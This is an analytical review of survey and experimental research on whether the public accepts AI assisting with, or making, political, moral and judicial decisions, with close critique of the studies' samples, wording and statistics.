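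The most popular answer, that AI should help "while I decide", also leaves out the difficult part of a political dispute, which is making one decision when people disagree. In the town with two possible shelter sites, an AI could explain the costs and travel times to every resident, and each could then decide which site they prefer. They would still disagree, and the town would still need a vote, a council or an arbitrator to choose one. We therefore learn little from that answer about what people would accept once their neighbours have decided differently.

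People often prefer AI to humans when the role is to help with a decision rather than make it. In the ninth dialogue, 47.8 per cent wanted AI assistance with decisions about spending local taxes or resources, and 28.0 per cent wanted human assistance. The figures were 46.7 and 35.8 per cent for local services, and 40.9 and 22.2 per cent for rules about online content.

Journalists can easily turn a preference for AI help with decisions into support for AI making them. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) correctly describes the finding as a preference for AI "decision support", but then asks whether people would really rather let an AI agent set tax policy and grant liquor licences. Respondents had not said this, and the article later reports that only 3.7 per cent would let AI make the actual choice.

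An AI that speaks for someone falls in a grey area between helping and deciding. About 30.6 per cent of respondents were comfortable having an AI generate their arguments, and 26.6 per cent would let it represent those arguments. Only 9.5 per cent were comfortable sending it to a meeting in their place. The Collective Intelligence Project worries that people could move gradually from one kind of use to the next until AI participation becomes the default without anyone having chosen it.

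Nearly half of respondents (48.7 per cent) also said that one of the main obstacles to having a say was that their view would not change anything. Yet 77.2 per cent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI gave them a personalised report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household. This figure is likely to be too high, because people often say they will participate and then don't, but it fits the general pattern of people wanting AI to make their own voice more effective.

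The sample has serious limits. The project recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. They were disproportionately urban and digitally engaged, and 67 per cent were under 35. The sample averaged 16 people per country across 69 countries, far too few for national estimates. The project says the dialogue is not a nationally representative opinion poll, but its post on the 2025 index describes the dialogues as drawing on "a representative sample of the globe". Younger and more digitally engaged people tend to be more favourable to AI, so the 3.7 per cent probably overstates public support for AI decisions.

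### What the 58 per cent figure means

The Collective Intelligence Project has attached the same figure, 58 per cent, to two different claims. *Democracy and AI*, a review of the project's work in 2025, reports that 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI*, which presents the project's 2025 index report, gives 58 per cent as the share who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37 per cent as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions. CleanTechnica quotes a passage from the index report with the same two numbers.

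The index report therefore supports 37 per cent for the claim about decisions. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, also gives 37 per cent. The project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 38 per cent across three rounds in March, May and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people. The 58 per cent in the annual review is most likely a mistake. The difference matters because 58 per cent would make those who think AI would decide better a majority rather than a minority.

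The claim about trust may be loosely worded too. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58 per cent of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to. If this is where the number comes from, it is the share who trust chatbots, not the share who trust chatbots more than representatives. Someone who trusts both might trust their representative more. The figures do imply that at least 30 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot but not elected officials.

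The share of people who agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives shows little sign of a trend. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, it rose slightly in each round of 2025, but by the ninth dialogue it was 36.6 per cent, a little below the 2025 average. Samples of about 1,000 people have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points even if the sampling is perfect, so opinion may not have moved at all. The same post says that "the global public" consistently reported that AI could make better decisions, but only just over a third of respondents held that view.

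Trust in chatbots is high partly because trust in politicians is low. According to the OECD's *Political voice barriers to participation and implications for trust in government*, 40 per cent of people across OECD countries believe elected officials do not care about people like them. Tech and Social Cohesion cites an earlier OECD survey in which 69 per cent of people who felt they had a say in what the government does had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22 per cent of those who felt they had none.

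A chatbot also has a much easier job than a representative. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University quoted by CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots are always available, focus entirely on one user and patiently answer every question, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. A representative has to disappoint some constituents to help others. An AI that decided where to put the shelter would have to do this too, and the residents who lost might stop believing it acts in their interests. People's trust in their own chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they would trust an AI to rule on a dispute with their neighbours.

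CleanTechnica also reports a question closer to a dispute, about who would weigh respondents' interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40 per cent chose an AI system and about 31 per cent chose a person. Most of those who expect AI to be fairer still do not want it to decide.

### Parliaments in Britain and Japan

National surveys with better samples find less enthusiasm, even for AI that only helps politicians. *Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan, matched to the population by gender, age and political orientation. Respondents rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking ..." from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The analysis covered 990 British and 2,117 Japanese responses.

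| Average support (1 to 5) | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping parliamentarians | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of British respondents did not support AI help for MPs at all, and nearly four in five completely rejected AI decisions. Given that many scores of 1, the British average of 1.40 for AI decisions means that at most about one in ten respondents chose 4 or 5. This is far below the 31 per cent of Britons who supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms three years earlier.

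The wording probably explains some of that difference. The mention of robots may have put people off, and an algorithm that holds a few seats has less power than one that makes politicians' decisions. "For politicians" is also ambiguous, since it could mean on their behalf or instead of them. But chatbots had become familiar by late 2024, and this had evidently not won people over to AI government.

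The survey may exaggerate how firm opinions are, because its results exclude people who skipped a question or answered "don't know". They were a quarter of the British sample and nearly a fifth of the Japanese one, and some may have been undecided about a parliament run by AI.

The gap between support for AI that helps and support for AI that decides was 0.72 points in Britain and 0.27 in Japan. Real parliaments have mostly used AI for help, such as transcribing debates and sorting public comments, so British respondents may have been objecting to the use furthest from current practice. Pickering and colleagues suggest that cultural optimism about robots helps to explain Japanese attitudes. Japanese respondents may instead have tended to choose answers nearer the middle of the scale, whatever the question.

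The researchers then used regressions to see which people were more supportive, holding other measured characteristics constant. In both countries, people who thought AI was beneficial or felt able to use it were more supportive, and people who feared it were less supportive. Women were more sceptical than men, though in Britain much of this difference disappeared once the researchers took attitudes to AI into account. Older people were less willing to let AI make decisions.

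British graduates rated AI help slightly higher than non-graduates did, but rated AI decisions 0.16 points lower, holding attitudes to AI constant. More educated people may distinguish more sharply between advice and decision power. All the characteristics together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in support for AI decisions, so someone's age, politics and feelings about AI would not predict their answer very well.

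In Britain, right-wing respondents were more supportive of AI decisions, which surprised the researchers. Moving from the far left to the far right of an 11-point scale was associated with about 0.4 points more support. In the discussion, Pickering and colleagues write that support in Japan was higher on the left, but their estimates for Japan are close to zero and none is statistically significant.

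The results on trust count against the idea that people turn to AI because they are disillusioned with politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both AI help and AI decisions. In Britain, they were more supportive of AI help, but trust made no significant difference to support for AI decisions. If disillusionment were the main reason, people with little trust in the government should have been the keenest to replace politicians. Perhaps they expected the same government to buy and control the AI. Pickering and colleagues cite a German study by Pascal König, which similarly found that people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics.

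Disillusionment could still affect how people answer a direct comparison. A resident who is angry with the council may say a machine would do better, because the question gives her a chance to criticise the council. She may still say no when asked separately whether she supports putting a machine in charge, because she is then thinking about the machine.

### AI as one voice among several

In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) looked at how much weight people want AI to have, rather than treating its decision power as a yes-or-no question. Across three studies in the United Kingdom, respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, but they did not want to exclude it entirely. They preferred it to give these people input and advice rather than to decide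 by itself.

This helps to explain why polls disagree so much. A resident might want, say, 15 per cent of the decision about the shelter to depend on an AI's assessment and the rest on the council, the voters and some housing experts. She could truthfully say that she favours AI in political decisions, that she opposes AI making political decisions, and that AI should help. A poll that asked about only one of these statements would classify her differently depending on which one it used.

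Respondents in the three studies thought that AI would contribute less to the legitimacy of a decision than humans would. They thought it would contribute mainly output legitimacy, much like human experts. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) summarises the finding as nearly equal trust in AI and experts on results such as efficiency and performance. People seem to see AI as a kind of unelected technocrat that may be good at getting results.

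Acceptance also depends on the type of decision. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Japan and found that both groups were relatively open to AI handling routine administrative work, but less so when decisions were complex or required discretion. For example, residents might let an AI check whether a school meets fire regulations, but not let it decide whether a shorter walk to a clinic justifies more noise for the neighbours. People therefore want AI least for the decisions involved in settling political conflicts.

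### Comparing AI with biased humans

Opinions about AI also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI systems made the decisions, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

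Thinking about AI first made people more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while thinking about human recruiters first made them less worried about discrimination by AI. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that people pay closer attention to the shortcomings of human decision-making once AI is a conceivable alternative.

If the same thing happens in politics, polls that mention unpopular politicians will find more support for AI than polls that mention AI alone. This would fit the contrast between the 36.6 per cent who thought AI could decide better than representatives and the unenthusiastic answers that Pickering and colleagues received. A mayor who wants residents to accept an AI's choice of shelter site could also use this effect, by first reminding them how badly the council handled the last one.

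However, the experiment measured worry about discrimination, and someone can think an AI is less biased than a recruiter without wanting it to choose who gets the job. Hiring also differs from politics because most people agree that discrimination is wrong. Residents who disagree about the shelter itself may also disagree on what an unbiased decision would be.

### Acceptance is higher in less democratic countries

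The ninth dialogue included people from 69 countries, but its sample was too small to show how countries differ. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used a much larger online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. It compared each country's average attitudes to AI with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10 and covers elections, civil liberties, political participation, political culture and how well government functions.

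People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI, trusted it more and considered it more trustworthy. Other differences between the countries explain part of this. After Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for income, age, education and how much people knew about AI, a country five points higher on the Democracy Index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the 1-to-7 scales measuring attitudes to AI. The relationship remained statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness but not for trust.

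The researchers left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt to check whether a few unusual countries were responsible for the pattern, but it remained. It also remained when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the current AI boom, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because AI had weakened democracy in countries where AI was popular. Before adjustment for other factors, differences in democracy accounted for 35 to 40 per cent of the extra acceptance of AI in emerging economies.

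They offer several possible explanations. People used to opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less. They may have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the system they live under and extend the same tolerance to AI. In countries where criticising official policy is risky, people may also give more positive answers about a technology that their government promotes.

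These are correlations between 47 national averages, so they cannot show that democracy makes people sceptical of AI, or that the people who accept AI in a given country are the ones who care least about democracy. König's German study is more direct evidence on the second point. According to Pickering and colleagues, he found that people who favoured liberal or participatory democracy were more sceptical of AI in political decision-making, while people who cared mainly about results were more supportive.

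The 47-country survey also concerned AI in general, including whether people would rely on its output or share information with it. A person in Cairo who is happy to use a chatbot at work does not necessarily want it to write laws. Democracy is clearly not the only factor in support for AI decisions. Britain and Japan are both established parliamentary democracies, yet their average support differed by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, a bigger gap than Kiss and Rosa-García found between countries five points apart on the Democracy Index.

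## Why do people resist AI in moral decisions?

Many people who expect an AI to decide well still don't want it to decide. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may believe that moral decisions require feelings, which machines lack, or that every moral case is unique. They may worry about having nobody to blame if a decision turns out badly. They may expect an AI to weigh lives coldly against each other. They may also object on principle, however good the results are. The explanation matters because a more reliable AI could reassure people who fear mistakes but not people who think a machine has no right to decide.

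### Machines without minds

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies on whether people want machines to make decisions about life, death and freedom. In most of them, online participants from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine decision maker. They then rated whether it was appropriate for it to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a score from 1 (least permissible) to 5 (most permissible).

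| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

In one study, participants considered a surgery that could save a boy from paralysis but had a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and the hospital could not reach his parents. Participants preferred that a doctor rather than a machine make the decision, even when they knew that the machine had chosen surgery and the boy had recovered. In a larger study about a drone strike, success made both the officer and the machine more acceptable as decision-makers, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

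Bigman and Gray concluded that expecting worse decisions is not the only reason people object to machines making moral decisions. However, someone who reads that a machine's risky decision turned out well once may still worry about its reliability, because a single good result could be luck.

Bigman and Gray's explanation was that people think machines lack a complete mind. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion. In the parole study, participants rated the machine's agency at 2.73 out of 5 and the human committee's at 3.88. The gap in experience was much larger, at 1.20 against 3.70. In several of the studies, the difference in how permissible participants found human and machine decisions was no longer statistically significant once Bigman and Gray controlled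 for perceived mind.

This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost everyone gave the machines the lowest possible rating for experience, so statistics can hardly separate the effect of lacking feelings from the effect of being a machine. In the surgery and drone studies, participants also rated the decision maker's mind after judging whether it should decide, so a general dislike of the machine could have lowered both ratings.

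The parole study also described the committee as including legal and mental health experts and "representatives of the community", and the machine as a supercomputer that government agencies used for calculations. Some participants may have preferred the committee because it represented people, regardless of whether they thought a machine could feel.

A better test is to vary how much feeling a machine seems to have. Bigman and Gray played 240 participants a recording of the hospital's computer, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version scored 2.43 for permissibility and the flat one 2.29, not a significant difference. But participants rated even the expressive machine's capacity for experience at only 1.95 out of 5, so most evidently didn't believe it had emotions.

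Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional voice also unnerved people, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Research on robots offers some support for this. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) found that a robot's appearance affects how people judge its moral decisions. A company is therefore unlikely to get the public to accept its AI as a judge by giving it a compassionate voice.

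### Expecting cold calculation

No other researchers seem to have directly replicated the 2018 studies by repeating the same scenarios with new participants. The closest recent test is the University of Kent research on AI moral advisers. It concerns advice, not decision power, but its major advantage is that the human and the AI gave exactly the same advice for the same reasons.

In the first experiment in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read moral dilemmas. In one, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find them all. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice because it served the greater good, or rejected it because killing is wrong. Half the participants read that the advisers were human experts,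 and the other half read that the advisers were AIs.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They would also blame someone more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 1,030 people, which included gentler dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should spend a week building houses for charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation.

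People seem to expect AI to reason coldly. In the second experiment, participants expected AIs to give more utilitarian advice than humans, meaning advice that aims for the best overall consequences even if one person must be sacrificed to save several. This expectation could explain why people distrust AI, since they also tend to distrust anyone who recommends killing for the greater good.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both refused to sacrifice anyone, so advice to sacrifice someone can't explain all of the distrust. After Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending a sacrifice lowered trust in the human adviser more than trust in the AI. They suggest that people may react less strongly to this advice from an AI because they already expect it.

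Whether people agreed with the advice predicted their trust far more strongly than whether the adviser was human. The researchers told the University of Kent that trust depends on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses, not only on its accuracy. This is a problem for an AI that settles disputes, because the two sides may be comfortable with different kinds of reasoning. In the town with two possible shelter sites, an AI that chose the school because it would help the most people might reassure the charities but confirm the neighbours' worst fears.

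### Enforcing a rule or deciding what is right

People object less to an AI that enforces somebody else's moral rules than to one that makes moral decisions itself, as the final experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* showed. Participants imagined a clothing company that wanted to treat the workers in its supply chain fairly. The company had either adopted outside rules and needed someone to enforce them, or it needed someone to define acceptable treatment. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI).

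Even for enforcement, the average answer was slightly below 50, so participants leaned towards the human. But answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points, which means many people were close to one end of the slider or the other.

The paper's other four experiments were more favourable to AI. In one, 299 participants rated a bank in which either an AI or an executive made sure the bank behaved ethically. They rated the bank at 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive, and were less likely to suspect the AI of ulterior motives. They had read that the bank paid its executives according to profits, so the AI was being compared with someone who had a reason to cheat. In the final experiment, the human was named and was not an executive, which may be why the AI no longer scored higher.

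Suspicion of human motives can make AI more attractive. A resident who thinks the mayor owns land near a proposed warehouse might prefer an AI to check whether each site meets the town's rules. This helps only while everyone accepts the rules. If the dispute is about how much the neighbours' quiet should matter, the resident may still want a person to decide, probably someone other than the mayor.

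The participants' frequent comments that moral situations are unique offer some support for that explanation. However, the researchers' category for these comments covered any comment about moral situations being emotional, subjective or complex, which are different objections. A more capable AI might handle complexity, including cases unlike any it has seen before, but it could not make a subjective question objective.

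### When people are unsure themselves

Most of these studies use dilemmas on which participants already have an opinion, so some participants may reject an AI's judgement because they disagree with it. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, looked for a case that people hesitate to judge. They chose justified defection, which means refusing to help someone who has a reputation for not helping others, such as a selfish colleague. Such a refusal could be a fair way to discourage selfishness or could be vindictive, and most participants rated it close to neutral.

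In the first experiment, a manager then judged the refusal to be either good or bad. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports that acceptance did not differ significantly between human and AI managers. In the second experiment, participants compared a human and an AI manager who disagreed. They preferred the AI's judgement only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when these judgements were reversed.

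These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines making moral judgements. The researchers suggest that a human manager who approves of the refusal seems to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict seems more like it is applying a rule impersonally. This is a guess, because they did not measure what motives participants inferred, but it fits the finding that people suspect AIs of ulterior motives less than they suspect humans.

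The stakes were also much lower than in a parole hearing or a drone strike, since the manager only expressed an opinion about an employee. Research on courts is similarly mixed. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) reviews some studies in which people trust human judgement more than AI, some in which they trust AI more, and others that find no difference.

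### Having nobody to blame

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared several explanations at once. They asked 589 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant rated 12 of these from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Participants also ticked whether each one was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability.

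The table shows the average rating of some uses that involve disputes or public authority, with the share of participants who ticked four of the qualities.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Risky | Benefits someone | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to resolve personal conflicts | 3.79 | 34% | 46% | 31% | 45% |
| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 25% | 52% |
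| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 50% | 67% |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 29% | 44% | 65% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% | 62% |

People were close to neutral about AI that helps with a personal conflict and clearly negative about AI that judges a civil dispute. The two items differ in subject as well as in how much authority the AI has, so the 1.15-point gap can't be attributed solely to dislike of giving AI decision power. Even help with a personal conflict scored slightly below the midpoint of 4.

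The five qualities together predicted 91 per cent of the differences in average acceptability between the 100 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent, so people seem to care about more than whether an AI does more good than harm. Participants may have inflated the 91 per cent figure by ticking bad qualities for anything they disliked. When Eriksson and colleagues balanced the views of people who accepted and rejected each use, the qualities still predicted 47 per cent of the differences.

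Reduced accountability was a significant predictor of resistance to organisations' uses of AI but not to personal ones. This makes sense because someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a quarrel is still responsible for what they do, while someone an AI judge rules against may not know whom to hold responsible.

Concern about accountability explains little of why people accept some official uses of AI more than others. In the model for organisations, a use that everyone thinks reduces accountability scores about 1 point lower than one that nobody does, while the equivalent gap for unnaturalness is 2.6 points. The share of people who saw reduced accountability was 52 per cent for traffic tickets and 62 per cent for criminal sentences, which accounts for only about 0.1 points of the drop in acceptability between the two. Higher perceived risk accounts for about 0.6 points and greater unnaturalness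 for about 0.7. Most people think both uses reduce accountability, so this concern lowers both scores by a similar amount.

People may also blame whoever relies on the AI. Myers and Everett's participants blamed people more for following an AI's advice, so a council that defers to an AI might be criticized more for a bad decision than one that decided the same thing itself. But officials may hope to escape blame by deferring to an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), which reports experiments where people could let an AI play economic games for them, notes that people can delegate to avoid blame for selfish decisions. Residents who suspect their council of doing this have a reason to oppose the AI even if they think it reasons well.

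### Why good advice doesn't earn authority

People often think AI reasons well about morality. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a human or OpenAI's GPT-4 had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher than the humans' on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In 2025 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

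These findings are compatible with the aversion that Bigman and Gray found. In Aharoni's study, participants judged writing without knowing its source. Myers and Everett kept the writing the same and changed the source, and trust fell when participants believed the adviser was an AI. A person can therefore prefer an AI's writing in a blind test and still trust it less once they know an AI wrote it.

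Lower trust doesn't necessarily make advice less persuasive. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on whether to push one man off a footbridge to save several others. The advice changed how acceptable participants found the sacrifice, and the effect was the same whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. An AI may therefore considerably influence people who would never agree to let it decide.

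People can check the reasons behind advice and ignore it if the reasons are bad, but a binding decision applies to them even if its reasons don't persuade them. For example, few people would let an advice columnist decide who gets custody of their children, even if they admire the columnist.

Bigman and Gray found a similar split when they asked 100 participants who should decide about the boy's surgery. Sixty-eight wanted the machine to have some part in the decision, but only 4 of them wanted it to decide. The other 64 wanted the doctor to decide after receiving the machine's recommendation, and the remaining 32 participants wanted the doctor to decide alone.

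Handing decisions to an AI also means accepting answers that nobody has seen yet. The neighbours of the proposed shelter might agree with an AI's analysis and still worry about what it will recommend when the town has to choose a site for a prison. Myers and Everett's participants doubted an AI's future advice even when they agreed with its current advice.

### What better performance could change

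The title of Simon Friis and James Riley's working paper on resistance to AI at work, "Performance or Principle", is a useful way to divide these objections. An objection is about performance if a good enough AI would remove it, and about principle if no improvement in the AI's results would. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes how Friis and Riley questioned the assumption that more capable and cheaper AI will lead to widespread automation.

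Bigman and Gray's last study suggests that many objections depend on how well the machine performs. Participants chose whether a doctor or a machine should decide about a boy's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, only 7 per cent of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 per cent chose the machine. The remaining 28 per cent may have objected on principle or doubted the stated success rates.

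In another version of the study, each participant read about only one decision maker. Participants did not rate the machine as significantly more permissible when its success rate was 95 per cent rather than 75 per cent, but the higher rate didn't make the human doctor more permissible either. People apparently pay little attention to performance when they rate a single decision maker, so this result doesn't show that they reject machines however well they perform. The direct choice is better evidence of what they would accept.

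This argument works well for surgery because everyone wants the boy to walk again. The residents arguing about the shelter share no such goal, so they could not agree on what a 95 per cent success rate at choosing sites would mean. Better performance should reassure people who fear factual mistakes, but it would not settle the dispute about values.

Other objections depend on things besides the AI's results. A town could name an official to be accountable for the decisions of today's AI, and might fail to do so for a much better one. Designers could make an AI less utilitarian, which would please some people and annoy others.

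People may object less to AI as they become familiar with it, even if better results wouldn't change their minds. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), and that people with experience of a specific use tended to find that use less unnatural. It isn't clear whether experience made people more accepting, since people who dislike AI probably avoid it. Few participants had any experience of AI judges or AI sentencing, so this evidence comes mostly from more ordinary uses.

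Some people may reject AI in moral decisions however well it performs, like the respondents to the ninth Global Dialogue who said that AI should never make the rules. But surveys may overstate this refusal, because respondents lose nothing by rejecting a better decision maker. Chan and Kurtis's registered experiment on AI judges and weapons should give a better estimate of how many people would refuse regardless of performance, because anyone who still refuses an AI that is 100 per cent better is probably not objecting to its performance.

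## In which disputes will people accept an AI judge, arbitrator or mediator?

People are more willing to let an AI judge a patent claim than a custody battle. They also object less to algorithms that help people than to algorithms that punish them. But the kind of dispute seems to matter less than people's general expectations of AI, which predicted their answers much better in the most detailed study of the question.

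### Patent claims and custody battles

Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, gave 1,384 Japanese adults 46 one-sentence disputes, ranging from copyright infringement to murder. Participants rated whether an AI or a human should judge each one, from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human"), with no neutral option. In a second study, 596 people rated the same disputes from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "neither".

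| Dispute | First study (midpoint 2.5) | Second study (midpoint 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Murder | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| Custody of children | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Illegal dismissal from a job | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| A town's decision that violated someone's human rights | 2.75 | 2.68 |
| Large-scale drug trafficking | 2.71 | 2.23 |
| Broken contract | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Misuse of a patent or trademark | 2.52 | 2.33 |
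| Online scam | 2.48 | 2.32 |
| Car crash after running a red light | 2.46 | 2.43 |

Factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, split the disputes into two groups. Fujita and Watamura call the first group institutional-procedural, which includes patent infringement, data leaks and broken contracts, and the second interpersonal-relational, which includes divorce, custody and child abuse. They suggest that people think the first group mainly requires applying rules consistently, while the second requires empathy. This is an interpretation, because they did not ask participants for their reasons.

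In the first study, the average rating was 2.65 for institutional disputes and 2.89 for interpersonal ones. The gap of 0.24 points is small, but its effect size was 0.84, meaning it was 0.84 times the standard deviation of the gaps between each person's two scores. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about four in five people leaned further towards a human for interpersonal disputes. In the second study, the averages were 2.67 and 3.12, with an effect size of 0.52. The two effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because in the second study the researchers divided by the spread of the ratings, not the spread of the gaps. The same calculation gives 0.38 for the first study, so the effect was larger in the second.

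The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. In both studies, people's scores for the two groups correlated at about 0.8, so someone who wanted a human judge for a divorce usually leaned towards one for a patent claim too. Ten of the 46 disputes also switched groups between the studies. Bribery of a public official, for example, was interpersonal in the first study and institutional in the second.

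It is also unclear whether people preferred a human overall. In the first study, they leaned towards a human in 44 of the 46 disputes. In the second, they leaned towards the AI in 43, including murder, and towards a human only for divorce, custody and helping someone die at their request. The second study's scale ran from 1 to 5, so its midpoint was 3, and the average for institutional disputes was below that. Fujita and Watamura give the midpoint as 2.5 and write that the averages for both groups of disputes exceeded it.

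Several things could explain the reversal. Some people with a slight preference for a human may have chosen "neither" once they could. Participants in the second study first answered questions about the benefits and risks of AI, and the researchers excluded two-thirds of the people they had recruited. The disputes ranked similarly in both studies, so the studies are better evidence of which disputes people would hand to an AI first than of how many they would hand over.

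None of the 46 disputes was about what a community should do, such as where to put the homeless shelter. The closest was a dispute over a town's decision that violated someone's human rights, which came near the middle in the first study. The questions also didn't specify whether anyone could overturn the AI's judgment.

### Emotional and unusual disputes

In an experiment within the second study, participants read one of four introductions before rating the disputes. Each introduction described the disputes either as "common legal matters with established precedents and standardized procedures" or as rare matters that required case-specific judgment. Each also stressed either strong emotions and personal suffering or calm disagreements about facts. The 46 disputes stayed the same.

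Among people told that the disputes were common, the emotional introduction made women lean further towards a human, raising their average rating per dispute from about 2.4 to 2.8 (an effect size of 0.74). It made men lean slightly further towards the AI, lowering their average from about 2.6 to 2.4 (an effect size of 0.31). Among people told that the disputes were rare, it made no significant difference to either group.

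This result is too weak to plan a city's courts around. The combined effect of emotion, typicality and gender accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in ratings and was barely statistically significant. It was not significant in a larger sample of 1,075 people who had passed the attention checks, which included some who had misremembered their introduction. Excluding those people can also undo the benefits of random assignment, because some introductions may be easier to remember than others. After these exclusions, the four groups had 206, 141, 125 and 124 people. The introductions were also leading, since describing a matter as "requiring case-specific judgment" suggests that a human should decide it.

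Participants' expectations of AI, such as whether they thought it would be beneficial, explained about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings between people. The type of dispute explained about 2 per cent of the variation within each person's ratings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, two companies that think highly of AI may be more willing to use it for a bitter dispute than two sceptical neighbours would be for a simple one.

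### Helping and punishing

According to a theory by the political scientist Shir Raviv, people are more likely to accept an algorithmic decision if it assists people rather than sanctions them, and if the algorithm has to draw conclusions about groups rather than individuals. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* summarises experiments in a national US survey in which this pattern held across a range of policy areas.

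"Assist" here means helping the people affected, for example with welfare payments, rather than just advising an official. By this theory, residents should be most comfortable with an algorithm that predicts which districts will need more shelter beds, and least comfortable with one that decides whether a particular man should go to prison. One likely reason is that a prediction about a district can be useful even if it is wrong about many of the people there, while a mistake about one man can put him in prison.

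Other evidence suggests that punishment is only part of the explanation. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, Americans found it more acceptable for AI to issue traffic tickets than to judge small claims, even though a ticket is a punishment and many small claims are just about who owes whom money. In the second study in Japan, people leaned furthest towards the AI in disputes over drug trafficking and drunk driving. Perhaps people care less about who judges a case when they think the rule is clear and have little sympathy for the accused.

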